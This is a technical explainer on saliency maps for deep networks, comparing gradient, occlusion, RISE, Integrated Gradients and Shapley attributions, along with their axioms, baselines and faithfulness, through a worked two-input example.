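# Saliency maps as explanations of deep network decisions, and how they relate to proxy models and explanation by example

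## Deep network decisions and three ways to explain them

A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a text, for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. On a photograph, the map is usually a coloured overlay, brightest over the regions with the highest scores. Researchers use saliency maps mostly to explain the decisions of deep neural networks, which have many layers of learned arithmetic that nobody can follow by reading them. They also explain these decisions with proxy models, which are simpler models that imitate the network, and with examples, which are real or generated cases that resemble the one being explained. These three methods overlap, since many saliency maps are the coefficients of a small proxy model, and some systems use map-like scores to choose their examples.

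### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. A standard small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Performance Analysis of Deep Learning Workloads on Leading-edge Systems* (2019) describes the task as naming the digit, from 0 to 9, shown in a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

In a simple network, the 784 pixel values enter the first layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function, very often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer, and so on through the network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the network classifies the training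 images well. The weights and any other learned numbers are the network's parameters.

The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If S_c is the logit of class c, the probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. Suppose someone writes a 4 whose two upper arms almost touch, and a network produces a logit of 6 for the class 9, 5 for the class 4 and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Softmax then yields 72% for 9 and 27% for 4, so the network misclassifies the digit.

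A class's probability can change even when its logit does not. If the logit for 4 dropped to 3 and nothing else changed, the probability of 9 would rise to 93%. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generates images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the search could raise the probability merely by lowering the logits of rival classes. The saliency maps that the paper introduces also use logits. Anyone explaining "the network's decision" therefore has to state whether they are explaining a logit or a probability.

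The gradient of a logit with respect to the image has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes and the others stay fixed. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. The approximation holds only for small changes, because the network as a whole is not linear. Backpropagation computes all 784 entries in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm, but to compute gradients with respect to the weights instead of the image. The simplest saliency maps display the size of each pixel's entry.

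Convolutional networks and vision transformers recur throughout the literature on saliency maps. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so it detects the same local pattern wherever it occurs and produces a grid of activations with the same layout as the image. Early layers respond to edges and lines, later ones to textures and patterns, and the last ones to parts of objects, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) proposed the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into patches of, for instance, 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. Every layer mixes these vectors by self-attention, a weighted averaging in which any patch can draw on any other. The transformer also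 adds an extra vector, the classification token, and computes the class scores from that vector's final state.

### Why a list of operations is not an explanation

The owner of a deep network can print its every parameter and operation, but the printout would be too long for a person to check. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, gives the example of ResNet, a family of convolutional networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It says ResNet has about 5×10⁷ learned parameters and executes about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a single image. The operation count is consistent with the deeper versions of ResNet: *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018) lists 1.8×10⁹ operations for the 18-layer version and 11.3×10⁹ for the 152-layer one. Checking 10¹⁰ operations at one per second would take a person more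 than three hundred years. Even a complete check would explain little, because each line would record that one number multiplied another, and no line would correspond to a visible feature such as an arm, a gap or a loop.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "simulatability" to mean that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The printout lacks this property. By this test, a model's size matters more than its type. A linear model with enough inputs fails, as does a deep enough decision tree, and either can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

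Any usable explanation must therefore leave things out, and Gilpin and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary that means something to that person. It is more accurate if it lets people anticipate what the system will do in more situations. The full printout is perfectly accurate but impossible to interpret, while "it saw a closed loop" is the reverse. Gilpin and colleagues call accuracy "completeness", but in work on saliency maps that word also names an unrelated property, that the scores in a map add up to the output minus the output for a reference input. From here on, "completeness" refers only to this property of saliency maps.

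Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method along the whole curve from the most understandable description to the most accurate. Part of their reason is that they consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people cannot understand. Tests that rely only on human approval encourage this, because people tend to favour the simpler description.

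### Proxy models, saliency maps and examples

The same survey sorts explanations by what they explain. Explanations of processing show why a given input led to a given output, much as a trace of a program's run would. Explanations of representation describe the information a network holds in a layer, a single unit or a direction in activation space, much as one might describe a program's data structures. A third group consists of networks that designers made easier to explain from the start, for instance by training them to justify each answer in a sentence.

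Saliency maps are one kind of explanation of a network's processing. Such explanations reduce ten billion operations to something a person can understand. Gilpin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to build a proxy model that behaves like the original but is easier to explain. It may be a linear formula that holds only near one input, as in the method LIME, or a decision tree or set of rules for the whole network. The other is to produce a "salience map", which highlights the small portion of the computation that matters most. A proxy makes its own predictions, so a researcher can run it on a stated set of inputs and measure its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the network's. Because a saliency map makes no predictions, checking it requires a separate experiment, such as covering parts of the image one at a time and recording how the output changes.

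Unlike this scheme, Lipton's has a heading for explanation by example, alongside verbal explanations, visualisations and local explanations such as saliency maps. In the procedure, which Lipton credits to Caruana and colleagues (1999), someone runs a new image through a trained network, records the activations of a hidden layer, and finds the training images with the nearest activations. The user sees these images with the prediction. If the network classes a tumour as malignant, for example, the user also sees the tumours that the network represents most similarly. Doctors argue similarly when they cite case studies to support a treatment. In the terms of Gilpin and colleagues, the method belongs to two groups, since it uses the network's representation to answer a question about its processing. Twin systems, which pair a network with a case-based reasoner, are a more elaborate version.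 More recent surveys treat explanation by example as a separate family. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), for example, contrasts saliency maps, which concern where in the image the evidence lies, with prototype-based methods, which concern what known case the image resembles.

For the misread 4, a saliency map for the logit of 9 would mark the pixels at the top of the digit, where the two arms almost meet. A linear proxy, fitted to slightly altered copies of the digit, would be a short formula in which ink in that gap raises the score for 9 and blank paper lowers it. An explanation by example would show the training images with the most similar activations, perhaps several 9s with narrow, angular loops. All three explanations could be correct, and they suggest different next steps. After seeing the map, one might erase a few pixels near the gap and run the network again. One could use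 the formula to estimate the score of a neater 4, and after seeing the examples, one might check whether the training data contain enough 4s in this handwriting.

In the forms described here, all three are post-hoc, meaning they explain a trained model that was not built to explain itself. The alternative is to build the explanation in, either by using a model simple enough to read or by adding an explanatory part to the network before training. Lipton's argument for post-hoc explanation is that it leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged. Aysel and colleagues report that built-in explanation typically reduces performance somewhat. It should tie the explanation more closely to the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that this tie is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, the weighting mechanism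 inside transformers. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on the practice.

Explanations can also be local, covering one input, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. Saliency maps are local, and Lipton notes that a map may look quite different after a single pixel changes. One can define a global version by averaging the maps over a whole dataset, as Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) do in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*. This works best where each input position has a fixed meaning, as in a table with columns for age and blood pressure. In photographs, the average is hard to interpret because the same pixel may fall on a beak in one picture and on sky in the next.

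### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome, worse than having none.

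They also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but entirely unfaithful. The system classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered, but it actually highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their own decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Better user performance therefore shows that plausibility correlates with accuracy, but not that the explanations are faithful. People's ratings of explanations cannot show this either, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

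High fidelity does not prove that a proxy is faithful. One network might recognise a 9 by its closed loop and another by the amount of ink in the top rows, yet the two could agree on every digit in a test set. Concluding that a proxy reasons as the network does because it gives the same answers assumes that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as one of the unstated assumptions in much of the field.

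They ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree, for a given model and task or within a given region of inputs, rather than concluding that faithful explanation is hopeless. Every explanation is an approximation, so a determined critic will find some input on which any method goes wrong. They regard such counterexamples as unproductive when a method can only be judged "faithful" or "not faithful". There is still no agreement on how to measure degrees of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect measures rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

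### Two meanings of "saliency map"

The term "saliency map" is older than deep learning, and its first meaning is still in use. In 1985 Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed a model of human visual attention based on a two-dimensional map that records how conspicuous each location in a scene is. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) gives the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, which attracts attention whether or not the viewer is looking for it. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) turned the idea into a working computer model that combines image features at several scales into a single map, then selects locations in order of decreasing saliency.

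Predicting where people look is still an active field, and *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) uses "saliency" in this sense. The best predictors are now deep networks. On established benchmarks, they predict a new viewer's fixations almost as well as other viewers' fixations do, but performance drops by around 40% when researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

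The older kind of saliency map predicts where people will look, and eye-tracking recordings can prove it wrong. A map that explains a classifier concerns one output of one model, so it can change with the class in question or if someone retrains the network, even though the photograph and its viewers stay the same. Stefani and colleagues trained classifiers on labels alone and then measured how well the classifiers' saliency maps matched recordings of human gaze. For a 50-layer ResNet and a common mapping method, Grad-CAM, the average correlation was 0.74 on photographs of birds and 0.15 on chest X-rays. With Score-CAM, the same network reached 0.35 on the X-rays, so the correlation depends on the mapping method as well as on the network.

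Stefani and colleagues call the gaze recordings "ground truth" but do not count resemblance to human gaze as a merit in itself, and the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility supports their position. On photographs of faces, people looked mostly at the nose and the area around the eyes, while the ResNet maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. If the network does recognise expressions by the mouth, a map centred on the eyes would match the human recordings better but misrepresent the network.

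## What a saliency map measures: sensitivity, removal and contribution

The scores in a saliency map, also called attributions, can measure at least three quantities. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The effect of removal is how much deleting the feature lowers the output. Contribution is the share of the output that a method assigns to the feature. Heatmaps of the three look much alike, but their scores for the same input can differ completely.

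A function with two inputs is enough to show the disagreement:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The output grows with the sum of the inputs until it reaches 1, then stays flat. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, draw this function as a small network in which a hidden unit computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and the output is 1 − h. The inputs could represent a bird's beak and wing, either of which is enough for a full score. The output is 1 when both are present, at (1, 1), and 0 when both are absent, at (0, 0). The point (0, 0) will serve as the baseline, the reference input representing the absence of features.

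The measures give different results at (1, 1), and all of them are correct. The gradient is (0, 0). Deleting one input doesn't change the output, because the other input is enough to maintain it, but deleting both lowers the output by 1. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, two measures of contribution, assign 0.5 to each input.

### Sensitivity: the input gradient

Simonyan and colleagues arrived at their gradient maps by way of a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel affects the score. For a deep network this works only close to a given image I₀, where the gradient supplies the weights:

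S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

For a colour image, w has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value.

Pixels with large entries need to change least to affect the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. They tested this in the 2013 localisation challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used each map to start a colour segmentation and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning method, which was trained on marked object locations. Their network was trained only on class labels, so the gradients carried information about where objects were.

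In the two-input example, the gradient is zero because a slight change to either input leaves the sum above 1. We can conclude from this that a little camera noise would not alter the output, but not why the output is 1 rather than 0. Researchers use the term saturation for this flattening, in which a feature can have a large effect overall but almost none locally.

The absolute value also discards the sign. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signs useful on MNIST, where digits are always white, so a positive gradient is evidence for the class. On ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures from absolute values. Their explanation is that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. They also capped the scores at the 99th percentile, because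 a few pixels have such extreme gradients that the rest of the map can otherwise come out almost black.

### Why raw gradients look noisy

Gradient maps of photographs usually show bright specks scattered over both object and background. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the specks may be faithful, since a network could in principle depend on scattered pixels, but they think it more likely that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. Networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero are made of many linear pieces, and the gradient can jump wherever two pieces meet. To check for such fluctuations, they added noise too faint to see to an image, moved in small steps from the original to the noisy copy, and recorded the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed substantially, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

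SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with fresh Gaussian noise ε of standard deviation σ in each copy

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), explains that if the gradients keep their signs, the expected value of this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. The smoothed network's output at each image is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that image. Averaging absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

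SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, averaged over a neighbourhood of the input, and it does not solve saturation. In the two-input example, noise with σ = 0.15 pushes the sum below 1 in only about one noisy copy in a million, so the smoothed gradient stays almost zero. With σ = 1, the smoothed gradient would be about 0.24 for each input, but noise that strong would obscure a photograph.

The evidence that SmoothGrad improves maps was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps more coherent than raw gradients. This supports the maps' plausibility but doesn't establish whether they are faithful to the network. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that many of the noisy copies contain values outside the valid pixel range. For a fully white pixel, about half the copies do. It calculates that noise from such samples makes up as much as 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map.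 Other methods perturb the network's weights instead of the image, or perturb both, as *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes.

### Removal: occlusion and RISE

A more direct approach is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. For a patch p, the effect of removal is

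f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) tested whether a network recognised objects or only their surroundings by covering different parts of a photograph with a grey square and recording how the class probability changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. The part of an image that produces the strongest internal response may therefore not be the part that matters most to the classification.

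Occlusion can also miss evidence, as the two-input example shows. Covering either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the output at 1, so each input receives a score of 0. These scores are correct, because neither input is necessary while the other is present. A patch large enough to cover both would receive a score of 1. An occlusion map therefore depends on the size of the patch, and a small patch can miss any evidence that appears twice in the image.

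Random masks that hide many regions at once partly solve this problem. In Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*'s method, each mask starts as a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell is open or closed with equal probability. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it at random, multiplies the image by it and records the network's score. With N masks M₁ to M_N, pixel λ receives

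S(λ) ≈ Σ f(I ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ) / (N · E[M])

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and E[M] is the average openness of a mask. Apart from the smooth edges of the masks, this is the network's average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) also notes.

RISE scores an input by the average output when that input is kept, not by the drop in output when it is removed. Suppose a mask keeps or deletes each of the two inputs with equal probability. The four possible masks produce outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The output is 1 whenever either input is present, so RISE gives both x₁ and x₂ a score of 1. A third input that f ignores would score 0.75, the average over all four masks. An irrelevant pixel therefore does not necessarily score zero in a RISE map, and only the differences between pixels are informative.

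In one photograph of several sheep, a 50-layer ResNet also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, though they did not check. RISE needs no access to the network's interior, but it is slow. The researchers used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for the ResNet, whereas an input gradient takes a single backward pass. Some RISE maps were still noisy with that many masks.

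Every removal method must also replace the removed region with something. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas as a balloon. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, say more generally that a drop in score may come from the loss of an important feature or from the disturbance caused by the removal itself, and that the two are hard to separate. Tests that delete a map's highest-scoring pixels have the same problem. One remedy that Sarpong and Commey describe is to fill the region with content that is likely given the rest of the image, but this requires a second model to generate that content.

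### Contribution: gradient × input and Integrated Gradients

In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the natural measure of x₁'s contribution is w₁x₁, its weight times its value. Gradient × input extends this to networks by replacing the weight with the gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate uses only the slope at the current input, so it becomes inaccurate if the slope changes between that input and zero.

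At (1, 1) the slopes are zero, so the products are too, although the output has risen from 0 to 1. Gradient × input can also overstate a contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). When x is just above 10, the output is barely more than zero, but gradient × input assigns x a contribution of slightly over 10. When x is just below 10, the contribution is 0. The products tend to make sharper pictures than gradients alone, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradients have none.

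Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid relying on one slope by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Gradients assigns feature i the score

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from baseline to input. For a photograph with a black baseline, this gradually brightens the image. The integral averages the gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature i.

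In the two-input example, the path runs through the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α = 0.5, while the sum is below 1, and 0 after that. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 along the path, and each input changes by 1, so each input's contribution is 0.5. The two contributions add up to the output's full rise from 0 to 1.

That is a sensible way to divide credit between two inputs that increased together, but it does not show how deleting one would change the output. The 0.5 does not mean that the output would be 0.5 without x₁, since it would still be 1.

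In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and adding points if they do not. In the example, with 20 points, nine lie before the bend and one falls exactly on it. If the software treats the gradient at the bend as zero, each input gets 0.45 and the total is 0.9. Using 300 points raises the total to about 0.99.

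Because the scores are additive, one can also sum them over groups of features. For one molecule that a network classified as active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. Gradient and occlusion maps cannot, in general, be used to divide up a score this way.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost or payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Starting from the baseline, one switches features to their actual values one at a time and notes how much each switch changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

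φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in a random order.

The two inputs can be added in two orders. In each order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input's average contribution is 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same values, but this agreement depends on the symmetry of the point (1, 1). At (1, 3), whichever input comes first still raises the output to 1, so the Shapley values remain 0.5 and 0.5. Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, 3α), which reach a sum of 1 at α = 0.25, and assigns 0.25 and 0.75. It divides credit in proportion to the size of the inputs, while Shapley values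 depend only on the outputs when features are fully present or fully absent. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case and admit that preferring one division over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

A more practical difference is the amount of computation required. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of those runs would also use patchworks of image and baseline unlike anything in the training data.

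The formula also leaves open what v(S) should be. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare two common choices. The first sets absent features to their baseline values, as above. The second averages the model's output over data points that share the values of the features in S, which lets correlations in the data affect the explanation. In their example, the model computes y² and ignores x. The explained point is (5, 5), and nearly all other data points have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. Knowing that x = 5 is enough to identify the point, and hence the output of 25, so the second method gives x half the credit, 11.25. Similarly, for a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten variables, averaging over the data gave the seven unused variables non-zero scores, whereas the baseline method gave them zero.

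Someone studying what the data reveal about a prediction may want such scores, but they would mislead someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable.

### The axioms behind Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method mainly from three axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. They took this approach because they found that they could not use experiments to distinguish a bad map from a good map of a badly behaved model.

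The first axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues, which they call sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero score. Sensitivity here does not mean the response to small changes. At the input (2, 0), only x₁ differs from the baseline and the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient is zero because the sum is already past the bend. Input gradients and gradient × input therefore both violate the axiom. The requirement is hard to dispute for a measure of contribution, but Sundararajan and colleagues go too far in wanting all attribution methods to satisfy it. A gradient involves no baseline, and zero correctly describes the effect of slight changes at (2, 0).

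Implementation invariance requires identical scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. The argument is that training may settle on either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and such accidents should not affect the explanation. Integrated Gradients passes because gradients depend only on the function. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which passes scores back through the network layer by layer, does not. Consider the functions

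max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) both return 1. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of both networks. DeepLIFT's basic rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Sarpong and Commey list this rule as implementation invariant, but the counterexample of Sundararajan and colleagues shows that it is not.

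Whether the axiom is desirable depends on what the map is for. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends it on the grounds that scores might otherwise carry information about the architecture. But someone who wants a faithful account of how the network reaches its output may want that information. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about proxies also applies, because an invariant method cannot reveal the difference between two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

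Completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, which matters if the output is a quantity, such as an insurance premium. But it fixes only the total, so in the two-input example, scores of (1, 0) or (5, −4) satisfy it just as (0.5, 0.5) does. A further axiom, symmetry, excludes the first two because it requires equal scores for inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

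Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and two other conditions: a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of their scores, and features the function ignores get zero. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as stated. It relies on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost. A network's output can fall as an input grows, so its features can have negative scores. This allows methods that the theorem excludes, such as one using a path on which a feature overshoots its final value and then returns. Lundstrom and colleagues restored the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the function never decreases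 between baseline and input. They also corrected the claim that completeness implies the sensitivity axiom. This is true for Integrated Gradients, which gives unchanged features zero, but not for every method.

Even the symmetry axiom does not rule out every alternative to the straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lerma and Lucas that other practical path methods satisfy all the original axioms, though none is as simple. The axioms are therefore good reasons to prefer Integrated Gradients to gradient × input as a measure of contribution, but they do not make it the only defensible measure. Wang and colleagues add that a method may satisfy such axioms without producing anything useful.

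### What the baseline changes

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the factor (x_i − x′_i), so any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, this happens to black pixels however much the network depends on them. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. Gradient × input also gives black pixels zero, because it multiplies the gradient by a pixel value of zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that it could never highlight a black ball on a white background. Using a white baseline in Integrated Gradients causes the same problem for white pixels.

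The scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the two-input example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output there is already 1, so there is no change to explain and both scores are zero. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). For the same model and prediction, Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ when it is (1, 0), because only x₂ differs from that baseline.

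Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because one could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" vanishes, and a map that used this photograph as the baseline would partly reflect the microscope. They use a black image for object recognition and replace each word with a vector of zeros for text. No real word has this vector, but it works because unimportant words tend to have small vectors. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence itself.

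Another option is to average over several baselines. A TensorFlow tutorial that Lundstrom and colleagues cite combines black and white, so that black pixels at least receive credit relative to white. Expected Gradients averages over training images, which avoids comparing a photograph with a blank image that the network never saw. However, the resulting score is harder to describe, because it is relative to a typical image rather than to no image.

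### Where the variants differ

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from reference to input, the set of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through the layers. Expected Gradients changes the reference of Integrated Gradients. Blur Integrated Gradients changes the path, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually bringing it into focus. Guided Integrated Gradients also changes the path, using the model's gradients to choose each step. It remains complete but no longer guarantees symmetry. Occlusion measures only one of the terms that a Shapley value averages, the change in output when a feature is added to all the others, which explains why it misses inputs that can replace each other.

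The table shows the results of the main methods for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at three points. Absent inputs are set to zero, and RISE keeps each input with probability one half.

| Method | Quantity | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | sensitivity | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | drop after removal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| RISE | average output when present | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
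| Gradient × input | contribution, from one slope | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | contribution, along a line | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | contribution, over all orders | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

At (2, 0), the effect of removal equals two of the measures of contribution, because no second input can stand in for x₁. Removal and contribution differ when evidence is redundant, which is common in photographs. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two maps is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same choices. Many of these methods can also be written as linear proxies, and impossibility theorems limit what any of them can guarantee.

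### Which pixels are enough

A part of an image is sufficient if keeping it preserves the output when everything else changes. In the two-input example, x₁ and x₂ are each sufficient on their own, but neither is necessary. No row in the table shows this directly.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for such a part with a method called SEAMS. It learns a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the original pixel stays. Elsewhere the program substitutes a mixture of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a strongly distorted one. Over 2,000 steps, it adjusts the mask to minimise

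(difference between new and original output)² + λ × (size of the mask)

with the difference averaged over random crops, rotations and colour changes. The output can be a class probability or an internal representation, such as the final state of a transformer's classification token, and the choice affects which pixels the mask keeps.

Trędowicz and colleagues contrast sufficiency with sensitivity, and they count Integrated Gradients among the methods that measure responses to small changes. The input gradient does measure such responses, but Integrated Gradients compares the image with a distant baseline. Their main point still holds, because a score of 0.5 for each input does not show that either input alone would be sufficient.

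A sufficient region need not be unique. In the example, a mask that keeps only x₁, one that keeps only x₂, and a soft mask that keeps half of each all preserve the output equally well and incur the same penalty. Trędowicz and colleagues report that their masks on real images are stable across random starting points, but a stable search may still find only one of several sufficient regions. A pixel outside the mask is therefore unnecessary given what the mask keeps, but it may still matter to the network. The region is also sufficient only in combination with whatever replaces the pixels outside it. A blurred copy preserves the coarse layout of the scene, so a mask around a bird's head may be enough only because a bird-shaped blur remains in the rest of the image.

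## Saliency maps drawn from a network's internal layers

Input gradients, occlusion and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function that a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. Other saliency maps use the activations of an internal layer, or change the rules for passing a signal back from the output to the image. These maps could in principle reveal something about how the network gets from input to output. Gilpin and colleagues describe saliency maps in general as highlighting the small portion of the computation that matters most, but most maps drawn from internal layers still score parts of the input.

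### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for convolutional networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, each of which is a grid of activations from one filter. The network adds up each feature map over all its positions, and a single linear layer turns these totals into logits. If A_k(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at position (i, j), and w_k is the weight of that feature map for class c, the logit is

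S_c = Σ_k w_k Σ_ij A_k(i, j) = Σ_ij [Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)]

The bracket on the right is the class activation map, which has one score per grid position. The scores add up exactly to the logit if the last layer's bias is set to zero, as Zhou and colleagues do.

The only weights CAM uses are those of the last layer, so it describes the final step of the computation exactly but leaves out how the earlier layers produced the activations. To make a heatmap, a program enlarges the grid to the size of the image. This treats each activation as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, although in a deep network it also depends on a wide area around them.

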